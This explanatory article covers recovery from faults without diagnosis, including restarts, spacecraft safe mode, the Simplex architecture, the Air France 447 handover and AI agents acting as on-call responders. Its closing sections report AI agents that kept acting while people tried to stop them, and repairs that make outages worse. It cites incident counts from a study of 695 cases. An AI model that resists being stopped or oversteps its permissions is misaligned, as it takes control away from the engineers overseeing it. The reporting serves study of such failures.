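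Industrial guidance applies the principle to the most important alarms. According to Instrumentation Tools, EEMUA 191 advises that a safety-related alarm system should generally be independent of the system that controls the process. The 2022 IEC standard also covers independent displays for such alarms. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition of EEMUA 191 adds material on remote sites. At an unstaffed site, the link to the control room may be the only way to learn of a failure.

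Even a separate channel can fail, and a system that has lost all power cannot send anything. The system should therefore send a regular heartbeat, and the receiver should treat prolonged silence as a warning. Operators should also test the whole route from time to time, including whether the phone at the other end rings and somebody answers it.

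## How can a system return to a known mode before anyone knows what went wrong?

An engineer responding to a warning about an unknown state has no diagnosis, and a spacecraft or robot may have to act before anyone responds. Several methods can return a system to a known mode without identifying the fault, but each works only if a particular part of the system is still intact.

### Restarting

A restart discards the state a program has accumulated and returns the program to its start-up state, which its engineers have usually tested best. This works if the fault is in the discarded state. Restarting the heating controller that kept using a frozen reading of 19 °C would erase that reading, and the program could then detect that no new one was arriving. A restart would not help in the cold building, because the rule that cancels every boiler start after ten minutes is part of the program.

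A restart also discards useful work and interrupts the service. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, reduced this cost by restarting only small parts of a program. They adapted an online auction site so that each function, such as registering a user or browsing the categories, ran as a separate component. Anything worth keeping stayed outside the components, in a database or in a separate store for the users' current sessions. To restart one component, the server did the following:

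1. It destroyed every running copy of the component and stopped the work passing through it.
2. It released the memory and other resources that the component held.
3. It discarded most of its own records about the component.
4. It created and initialised a fresh copy.

Meanwhile, the rest of the site kept serving customers. The researchers ran the site with 500 simulated users and injected three different faults, ten minutes apart. They did the test twice, recovering once with microreboots and once by restarting the whole server process.

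| | Restart of the whole process | Microreboot |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests in total | 11,752 | 233 |
| Failed requests per recovery | 3,917 | 78 |
| Time to restart | 19 seconds | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favours microreboots because the session store in this test was inside the server process. A full restart therefore also erased the users' sessions, and requests kept failing afterwards. Keeping the sessions on other machines would have prevented those later failures but slowed responses.

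The researchers also injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. For 19 of them, restarting individual components was enough, or the fault cleared without a restart. The other seven included damaged database tables and memory leaks outside the application. These figures don't give a success rate for real failures, because Candea and colleagues found no published survey of such faults and chose theirs on the advice of engineers in industry. In four of the 19 cases, the site worked again but could still hold wrong data, for example after two users' ID numbers were swapped. Someone then had to correct the database by hand, and a full restart would not have helped.

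When a restart causes so few failed requests, it can make sense to try one before diagnosing the problem. In one test, 102 requests failed during the first second of waiting, compared with 78 for an average microreboot. Unnecessary restarts also matter less. Fifty microreboots cause 50 × 78 = 3,900 failed requests, slightly fewer than one full restart. A monitor could trigger 49 unnecessary microreboots for every necessary one and still cause fewer failed requests than a perfect monitor that restarted the whole process.

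The recovery program always tried the smallest restart first. If failures continued, it restarted the component that produced the web pages, then the whole auction application, the server process and finally the operating system. It alerted a person if none of this worked or if the same failure kept returning, because otherwise it could go on restarting forever.

### When a restart repeats the failure or adds load

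A failure will recur after a restart if its cause remains in the program, in saved data or in the surroundings. A partial restart leaves more state in place than a full one. Candea and colleagues demonstrated this with a component that opened its own connection to the database, locked some data and shared the connection with a second component. After a microreboot, which restarted only the first component, the second still held the connection open, so the data stayed locked until the session timed out. Restarting the whole process would have closed the connection at once.

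It is useful to ask separately whether a restart is safe to try and whether it will work. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* lists conditions under which a restart loses no data and leaves nothing inconsistent, but notes that meeting them does not guarantee recovery.

Restarting one machine also moves its work to the others. The remaining machine in a group of two takes twice its normal load, while each of the remaining seven in a group of eight takes about 14 percent more. Candea and colleagues measured the effect with 1,000 users per machine, double their usual number. When they restarted the server process on one machine, 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds in a group of two, compared with nine in a group of eight. When they used microreboots instead, the figures were three and zero.

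The restarted machine may also begin with empty caches, so its first requests take more work than usual. Clients that kept retrying while it was down can overload it as soon as it returns. Operators can limit the surge by restarting a few machines at a time and holding back some of the incoming work, as AWS's engineers did in 2025. The auction site could also tell clients to try again in two seconds, which hid roughly half of the failures a microreboot would otherwise have caused.

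### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft's *safe mode* is a known mode in which it does little except survive and wait for instructions. After detecting a serious problem, the onboard software typically follows these steps:

1. It stops activities that are not essential, such as scientific observations.
2. It secures electrical power, on many spacecraft by turning the solar panels towards the Sun.
3. It controls the spacecraft's orientation, or attitude, so that the panels and the antenna point the right way.
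4. It sends data to Earth and waits.

Returning a spacecraft to a known mode gives engineers time to diagnose the fault. It works only if the spacecraft can still control its attitude, generate power and communicate, and if waiting does no harm.

The New Horizons probe entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its scheduled Pluto flyby. Its main computer was compressing scientific data while writing the flyby commands to memory. Universe Today's *New Horizons Exits Safe Mode, Operating Flawlessly for Upcoming Pluto Encounter* (2015) quotes the project manager as saying that the two jobs together "were more than the processor could handle". The onboard autopilot switched to the backup computer, put the spacecraft into safe mode and had the backup computer contact Earth.

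Controllers lost the signal from New Horizons at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to Astronomy's *NASA’s New Horizons to return to normal science operations after spacecraft anomaly* (2015). *Pluto Probe Suffers Glitch 10 Days Before Epic Flyby* reports that a signal took about 4.5 hours to travel between the spacecraft and Earth. The backup computer must therefore have been transmitting by 10:45 a.m., more than three hours before anyone on Earth could see that something was wrong. Controllers could not have helped with the first response, and they had to wait about nine hours for a reply to each later command.

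Investigators found no fault in the hardware or software. NASA attributed the overload to a timing flaw in the command sequence and planned no similar operation for the rest of the encounter. Normal scientific work was due to resume on July 7.

During the flyby, waiting for instructions from Earth would have meant missing Pluto, so the team used a different fault response for those days, called "encounter mode". The mission's scientists explained in The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the computer would restart after a fault and rejoin the planned sequence, which would take about seven minutes. The team had scheduled the most important observations more than once, spaced so that one restart could not spoil every attempt.

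Safe mode made matters worse for Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe built to map water on the Moon. It launched on February 26, 2025, and controllers lost contact the next day. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) puts the mission's cost at $72 million.

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes how several faults combined. Safe mode used a stored value with the wrong sign, so it pointed the solar panels away from the Sun. The overvoltage protection had its limit set too low, and its false alarms contributed to repeated resets. The team corrected the panels' position but did not change the setting in permanent memory, so every reset pointed them the wrong way again.

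The resets also left the radio wrongly configured. For four hours, controllers could detect the spacecraft's signal and had prepared commands to turn the panels and correct the limits, but the radio could not receive them. After a third reset the radio was configured correctly, but within five minutes the battery was too low to run it. The board concluded that the team could have recovered from any single fault, given enough time.

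An end-to-end test of the panel pointing with the final flight software should have revealed the wrong sign, but engineers never ran one. A power specialist had worked out the correct voltage limit before launch, but nobody put it into the software. A safe mode that has not been tested end to end is not a known mode. The board also criticised the engineers for using automatic fault responses to manage a power supply problem whose root cause they did not know. A recovery that needs no diagnosis can give engineers time during a mission, but it is a poor substitute for finding the cause of a fault that already appears on the ground.

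MAVEN, a NASA spacecraft that had orbited Mars for 11 years, also failed while in safe mode. It passed behind the planet on December 6, 2025, and controllers never regained normal contact. A fragment of a recorded signal indicated that it had emerged from behind Mars in safe mode but was rotating unusually fast, at roughly 2.7 turns a minute, according to *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*. A review board concluded that the rotation had drained the batteries. Safe mode could do little because the spacecraft had lost control of its attitude. Investigators had not yet established the root cause when NASA ended the mission in June 2026.

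### Self-stabilisation

A self-stabilising system needs no special recovery mode, because its ordinary rules bring it back to a good state from any starting point. This works only if the rules stay intact and new disturbances stop for long enough. *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (Dijkstra, 1974) gave the first examples. For more than a year before that, Dijkstra had not known whether any interesting system could have this property. He noted that earlier designs usually stayed in a bad state once they fell into one.

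His simplest example is a ring of machines that take turns, for instance to use a shared printer. In a good state, exactly one machine has the turn. No machine can see the whole ring. For four machines, numbered 0 to 3, each one stores a number from 0 to 3 and reads only the number of its left neighbour. Machine 0's left neighbour is machine 3, which closes the ring. The rules are:

- **Machine 0** has the turn if its number equals its left neighbour's. It moves by adding 1 to its own number, and after 3 it returns to 0.
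- **Every other machine** has the turn if its number differs from its left neighbour's. It moves by copying that neighbour's number.

Suppose a fault scrambles the numbers so that all four machines have the turn. They can move in any order, one at a time. One possible run is:

| Move | Numbers of machines 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Machines with the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted start | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
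| Machine 0 adds 1 | 2, 0, 2, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 2 copies 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 1 copies 2 | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies 2 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3 |

After four moves only one machine has the turn, and from then on the turn passes round the ring. The number of turns cannot rise, because a machine that moves loses its turn and can give one only to its right neighbour.

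The extra turns must eventually disappear because only machine 0 can introduce a new number. The other three machines hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing. Machine 0 keeps adding 1 until it reaches a missing number. It then cannot move again until machines 1, 2 and 3 have copied that number in turn, replacing everything the fault left behind. This is why Dijkstra requires more possible numbers than there are machines besides machine 0, and why the machines cannot all follow the same rule.

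No machine can detect when the recovery is complete. In the fourth row of the table, machine 2 holds 0 and reads a 2 on its left, and machine 3 also has a turn. In the fifth row, machine 2 reads the same numbers but is the only machine with a turn. An outside monitor could measure progress by counting the turns, since the count never rises. But it would have to read all four numbers at the same moment, which is impossible in the systems where the method is most useful.

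Two machines may therefore use the printer at once during the recovery without either detecting it. Dijkstra guarantees only that the mistakes stop after a finite number of moves. That may be good enough for a printer, but not for two trains taking turns on a single track.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is for systems in which even a temporary mistake is unacceptable. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple, verified one. A decision module lets the complex controller run and switches to the simple one before the system becomes unsafe. It works the same way whether the complex controller has a bug or is in a situation its designers did not anticipate.

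Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program does the sorting. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any, so the final answer is correct whatever the fast program does.

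A moving machine is harder to protect because it cannot undo a bad movement. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still in the *recoverable region*. Yang, Islam and colleagues explain in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that this is the region in which the simple controller guarantees a recovery.

Suppose a warehouse cart is moving towards a wall at 4 metres a second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop from speed v with braking a is

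d = v² / (2a) = 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres.

If the decision module waits until the wall is 3 metres away, the cart hits the wall at 2 metres a second even though the simple controller works perfectly.

Switching at exactly 4 metres is also too late if the module checks the cart only every half second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. By then the cart has travelled 2.25 metres and reached 5 metres per second, and it needs another 6.25 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch if the wall is less than 2.25 + 6.25 = 8.5 metres away. More frequent checks or stronger brakes would let the complex controller run for longer.

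*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a switch on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a path. The decision module predicted the robot's position one or more 0.05-second steps ahead and switched if that position was outside the recoverable region. In 4,000 idealised simulations with reversed steering commands, looking one step ahead was always enough.

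This was not the case on the real robot. The researchers injected faults on circular paths with three different curvatures, using two simple controllers separately and together. The table combines the results.

| Steps ahead | Largest distance from the path | Switches to a simple controller | Breaches of the one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.05 seconds) | 11.44 metres | 48 | 27 |
| 5 (0.25 seconds) | 2.31 metres | 58 | 36 |
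| 10 (0.5 seconds) | 1.11 metres | 129 | 3 |
| 15 (0.75 seconds) | 0.68 metres | 70 | 0 |

The recoverable region came from a mathematical model that left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. The robot therefore responded less well than the model predicted, and the module switched too late. Making the module look further ahead compensated for this, but the researchers found the right distance by testing. Since the proof applies to the modelled robot, the evidence that the method works on the real one comes from these runs.

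Looking further ahead makes the module switch earlier, which can leave the complex controller underused. In three later runs on an urban track, the complex controller was a neural network trained to copy a human driver, and the module looked 12 steps ahead. Excluding the start and end of the track, the module switched away from the network only about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

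The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to Sha. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, and its backup uses control laws developed for the older 747. The aircraft should always stay within conditions that the backup can handle.

Simplex fails if the fault also affects the simple controller or the machine it controls. Sha requires engineers to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or prevent it from running on time. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so a controller designed for the undamaged machine may no longer work. The decision module also has to know where the system is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that it is difficult to build a safeguard for a driverless car without using machine learning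 to perceive other vehicles. Such a safeguard is much harder to verify than a check on a sorted list.

### Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants

Operators can also act without a diagnosis if their procedures start from the plant's condition. Before 1979, emergency procedures at American nuclear plants generally required operators to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it. After Three Mile Island, where operators misjudged what was happening, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants develop procedures based on symptoms.

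These procedures list a few *safety functions* that keep radioactive material contained. For pressurised water reactors built by Westinghouse, operators check six functions in a fixed order:

| Priority | Safety function | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nuclear chain reaction has stopped | Reactor power |
| 2 | Water is cooling the core | Temperature of the water leaving the core |
| 3 | Something is carrying the heat away | Water level and flow in the steam generators |
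| 4 | The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress | Pressure and rate of cooling |
| 5 | The containment building is holding | Pressure inside the building |
| 6 | The amount of cooling water is right | Water level in the pressuriser |

A short series of yes-or-no questions determines each function's colour. Green means satisfactory, yellow means slightly abnormal, orange calls for prompt action, and red calls for immediate action. If operators find a red function, they leave their current procedure and restore that function. If they find an orange one, they check the rest of the list for red functions before dealing with it.

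For example, if the steam generators stop carrying heat away, operators try to restore their water supply from any available pump. If that fails, they put cold water directly into the reactor's cooling system and release hot water and steam through relief valves. They take the same steps whether the cause was a broken pipe, a failed pump or a wrongly closed valve.

Operators still try to identify the accident, because a procedure specific to it can stabilize the plant more efficiently. Checks on the safety functions continue in case the diagnosis is wrong. The method depends on trustworthy readings and some working equipment. A complete loss of alternating-current power has its own procedure, because most of the usual remedies need pumps. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, flooding cut off power and many of the readings, so operators could not check some safety functions.

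### Confirming the return

A system that has restarted or entered safe mode may still be faulty. A monitor should confirm the return by measuring the service itself, if possible without using the part that failed, as the wall thermometer does in the cold building.

Candea and colleagues used two checks on their auction site. One looked for error messages and obviously wrong pages. The other repeated every request on a healthy copy of the site and compared the answers. Only the comparison could detect subtle faults, such as an altered bid amount. Few operators keep a perfect second copy running, but many can compare a sample of results with known correct answers.

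A system may resume service before its data is correct. Candea and colleagues call this "resuscitation" and reserve "recovery" for a system whose database is also fully correct. They report that financial institutions often restore service first and correct their records at the end of the business day. This is reasonable if people know which records are in doubt and the errors cannot spread in the meantime.

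The return to a known mode should also last through another restart, unlike the correction to Lunar Trailblazer's solar panels. It is safer to check what the system will load before it restarts.

A short quiet period is weak evidence of recovery. Suppose a fault strikes at random, once an hour on average. Even if nobody has fixed it, the chance of seeing nothing for ten minutes is e^(−1/6), about 85 percent, so operators who declare success after ten minutes will often be wrong. The chance of seeing nothing for three hours is e^(−3), about 5 percent.

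### Restoring full service in stages

Full service can bring back the conditions that caused the failure, so operators usually restore it in steps. In the retry example, where the normal load is 700 requests a second and the safe load is just under 500, they could proceed as follows:

1. Let in 400 requests a second until the backlog is gone and answers arrive within the three-second timeout.
2. Raise the load to 480, which is still safe.
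3. Check that retries have stopped and caches are full before passing 500, where the server becomes vulnerable again.
4. Raise the load to 600 and then to 700, and return to 400 if the queue starts to grow.

Each recovery step should last long enough for its effects to appear. AWS's 2025 outage showed that a recovered component can pass its backlog to the next one, so operators also have to watch the systems downstream.

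A machine under a Simplex architecture needs a margin, like the deadband on an alarm, before it returns to the complex controller. If it switched back at the edge of the recoverable region, it might immediately have to switch again. Jäger and colleagues therefore required the robot to move well inside the region first. They tried three margins in simulation and found no systematic difference, probably because recovery already brought the robot far from the edge.

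Moving too quickly between recovery modes can also do harm. Jäger and colleagues used two simple controllers, one that could recover from larger errors and one designed for higher speeds. All three breaches with ten steps of look-ahead occurred in tests that used both controllers. They attribute these breaches to the module switching directly to the faster controller, which had the smaller recoverable region.

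Operators also need a reason to think the trigger will not return, or that the system can now withstand it. The New Horizons team could resume normal work within three days partly because it had found the timing flaw and had no similar operation left to perform. If nobody has found the cause, operators can keep the suspect function switched off and restore the rest. It helps to save the logs and a copy of the program's memory before a restart, because the restart may destroy this evidence.

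## Should a person or a machine intervene?

A recovery plan has to specify whether a person or a machine carries out each step. An engineer may understand a situation that the software's designers didn't foresee, but may need half an hour to wake up, log in and read the alarms.

### What the choice depends on

The choice depends on how much time is left, how unfamiliar the situation is and whether anyone can undo a wrong intervention. A rough rule combines these considerations. Suppose that the failure costs D dollars a minute and that a person takes t minutes longer to respond than the machine. Let W be the cost of a wrong intervention, and let p and m be the chances that the person and the machine choose the right one. The machine should act first if

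D × t > (p − m) × W.

The left side is the loss from waiting for the person, and the right side is the value of the person's better judgment. The table assumes a delay of 30 minutes.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Value of better judgment | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failure: the machine is right 99% of the time, the person 95% | Any | None | Machine |
| Unfamiliar failure: 40% and 80%. Delay costs $50 a minute, a mistake $10,000 | $1,500 | $4,000 | Person |
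| The same, but delay costs $500 a minute | $15,000 | $4,000 | Machine |
| The same as the second row, but someone can undo a mistake for $500 | $1,500 | $200 | Machine |

The third row is uncomfortable, because the machine acts first even though it is probably wrong. Unfortunately, waiting would cost even more.

The person's advantage also depends on information from outside the failed system. In the frozen-sensor example, the engineer's judgment is worth waiting for only if the engineer has a separate thermometer.

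A person and a machine can also share the work, as when a spacecraft puts itself into safe mode and engineers on Earth decide what to do next.

### Air France 447

A *handover* is the moment when control passes from one controller to another. It is most dangerous when the new controller isn't expecting it.

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just left to rest, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Their airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. BEA, the French office that investigates air accidents, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

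| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed and lost about 50 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The co-pilot flying selects full thrust and continues to raise the nose. |
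| 97 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end. All 228 people on board died. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The trigger, incorrect speed readings, lasted no longer than 61 seconds on any display. By the time the displays were correct again, the pilots' own inputs had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

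The crew named the fault correctly within 11 seconds. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it. BEA thinks the co-pilot at the controls may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The air noise and the shaking could have suggested this, and at one point he said "I have the impression we have speed". The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times indicated that he should raise the nose. He may not have realised that the flight computers had switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

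The stall warning became misleading too. It relied on measurements of the angle at which the wings met the air, and the computers rejected these measurements when the indicated speed was below 60 knots. During the fall, lowering the nose could make the measurements valid again and restart the warning, while raising the nose silenced it. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently reacted to the warning by raising the nose.

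The crew escalated the problem by calling the captain, who was more experienced, but he had not seen how it began. His colleagues told him they had "tried everything". The stall warning was stopping and starting, and he did not identify the stall either. BEA considers it was probably already too late to recover.

The investigators attributed the accident only partly to the pilots. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their few simulator exercises on stalls took place at low altitude, and they were expecting the warning. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no display message identified this as the problem. Crews in earlier incidents had also dismissed stall warnings as false, so BEA thought other crews might react the same way.

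At the handover, the aircraft was also already slowing down, because its engines were at 84 percent of their reference speed and level flight required 95 percent. According to BEA, the safety model assumed that a crew would first control the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the failure to control the flight path made the fault harder to diagnose, which left the crew with no way to find the right procedure.

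### Why better automation can make the person worse

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the ones they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work that builds and maintains their skills. An operator who has been in control for an hour knows how the system has been behaving, but one who takes over suddenly has to work this out while the situation gets worse.

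Suppose an automatic controller needs help once in 10,000 hours and each operator supervises it for 1,500 hours a year. An operator then takes over about once every seven years. If engineers make the controller ten times as reliable, the interval becomes 67 years, and most operators will never face a real handover. Failures become rarer, but the operator who handles each one has had less practice. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training. Simulators help, but they can't prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has imagined, so operators also need to practise general strategies.

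Watching the machine is a poor substitute for practice, because people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. With Autopilot still on, the car drove under a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway.

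### A handover with a time limit

Car regulators have tried to design a handover that remains safe if the driver does nothing. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. While the system is on, it drives the car and must handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver can override it at any time.

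A normal handover has three stages:

1. The system makes a *transition demand*, which is a request for the driver to take over. The reason may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something else switches off.
2. The system keeps driving while it waits, for at least ten seconds according to Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute.
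3. If the driver does not take over, the system performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping in its lane or on the hard shoulder.

The system can begin this manoeuvre without waiting for the driver if the car or the system has a severe failure. It also performs an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that can't be avoided by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, this applies to a stationary obstacle closer than about 130 metres. The car travels 361 metres in ten seconds at that speed, so a driver could not have the full ten seconds to respond to such an obstacle.

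A driver can usually take hold of the steering wheel within ten seconds, but may need longer to understand an unusual situation. The co-pilots of flight 447 needed 11 seconds just to name the first symptom. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. Stopping in a motorway lane has its own risks, but the system can do it without the driver. As in the Simplex architecture, the car has to keep enough control in reserve to carry out this simpler response.

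### What the 2026 rules changed

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules cover vehicles with no driver to take over, for which a transition demand would be useless. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, adds that the rules rely more on this case, the manufacturer's safety management and the monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

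The rules took two legal forms, a global technical regulation and the draft UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Regulation No. 157 remains in force.

The new rules still allow systems that hand control to a person, and regulators are already debating that part. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed several amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists:

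- If the person is not properly engaged when the time runs out, the system should end the handover and bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a kind of safe state.
- The system should reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and take control back if the vehicle begins to respond unsafely.
- Entertainment that the vehicle allows only during automated driving should stop when the handover begins.
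- The person should have to show an appropriate response. Looking at the road and being able to reach the controls would not be enough.

Regulation No. 157 already covers the first and third points for lane-keeping systems, so the newer text seems less explicit about them. The fourth would address a weakness of many handovers, which is that touching the controls does not prove that someone understands the situation. On flight 447, for example, the co-pilot had the controls from the first second. Britain has separately pointed out that the new rules do not cover switching the system back on after a fault clears.

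### When the machine should take over from the pilot

Sometimes the person is the one who has failed. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that the ground goes unnoticed. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. It repeats three steps:

1. It combines the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map to build a profile of the ground ahead.
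2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled until its wings were level and then pulled up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows how little time there is. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height if it takes one second to roll level. After subtracting the effect of gravity, a 5 g pull-up leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to curve the flight path. The radius of the curve is 200² / 39, or about 1,020 metres, and the height lost in the curve is 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. The aircraft needs about 240 metres to recover. A pilot who took two seconds to understand a warning would lose another 200 metres.

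The designers also had to prevent nuisance activations. F-16 pilots often fly low and dive towards targets on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interfering. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions below avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way. A system triggered at a fixed minimum height would interrupt many safe flights, so this one waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can also override the recovery.

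In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor called for him to recover, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That figure depends on judging, in each case, that the pilot would not have recovered in time, although there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

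The conditions here favour a machine because only a second or two remains, the recovery is always the same, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. The map and the navigation system also work regardless of the pilot's condition. The autopilot on flight 447, by contrast, relied on the same blocked probes as the pilots' speed displays. The collision system is limited by its data too, so it cannot avoid a mast that is missing from its map.

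### When automation makes an outage worse

During the AWS outage of October 2025, health tests gave wrong results, so automatic failover removed healthy capacity from load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not end it until 9:36 a.m., when they disabled the failover.

Until engineers turned the failover back on at 2:09 p.m., it could not take capacity out of service if something really failed. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove through failover. With this limit, the system can still respond at once to a few broken machines, but a mistaken test cannot remove most of the service before a person investigates.

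A second automatic repair caused trouble in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Some Redshift machines could not renew their credentials, so software tried to replace them. New virtual machines could not start, so the groups of machines waiting for replacements could not answer queries. At 6:45 a.m., engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing. AWS restored the last affected groups at 4:05 a.m. the next day. Replacing a machine is sensible if a new one is available, but the software began replacing machines without making sure new ones were available.

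### AI agents as first responders

At most large software companies, engineers take turns being on call and must respond to alerts at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should respond first and call an engineer only for genuinely new problems. He is building a company around this idea.

His argument is mainly about attention. Companies set their alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily. An agent can investigate far more weak signals, such as a slightly unusual error rate, and test several explanations at once. It can then propose a code change, with supporting evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject. When it has to call someone, the investigation is already partly done. Under the warning rule described earlier, more alarms are worth raising because a false alarm is less disruptive when an agent responds first.

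Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example of such an investigation. An on-call engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find out why about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. This one success, reported by the company that sells the model, indicates that an agent can save time on a routine fault, but it doesn't show how often an agent would be wrong.

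Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many problems but worries about the rare ones they cannot. An agent needs permission to change a running system to repair it without a person. In a complex failure, it may try a repair that makes matters worse and call an engineer only after several attempts. The engineer then has to understand both the original failure and everything the agent has done since. Hochstein can also imagine people fighting agents that keep trying to make repairs.

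The two disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is beyond it. Tane's plan depends on the agent doing so, but the detectors for unfamiliar situations described earlier either missed failures or raised many false alarms. He suggests that a team start cautiously by giving an agent read-only access, letting it investigate the team's noisiest alert for two weeks and comparing its conclusions with the engineers'. This tests routine work well but reveals little about rare problems. If one alert in 200 comes from a new kind of problem, there is a 61 percent chance that 100 alerts will include none (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

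Whether an agent responds first and how much it may do are separate decisions. A team could let it investigate everything but make only small changes that are easy to undo, while an engineer approves the rest. Limiting the number of repair attempts would also prevent the long series of failures that Hochstein fears. But engineers still need practice. *The Ironies of AI²*, a conference talk (Reed, 2026), applies the ironies of automation to the use of AI during outages. If agents handle all the easy cases, new engineers will have few chances to learn before they face a hard one.

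### Failed handoffs to people

Some AI agents have kept acting while people tried to stop them. Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, among which they counted chatbots. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and one incident could belong to several. In 453 incidents a person took part in each step, and in the other 242 the agent acted on its own between contacts with a person.

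| Kind of failure | Person involved at each step | Agent acting on its own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not restore control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 6 | 54 | 60 |

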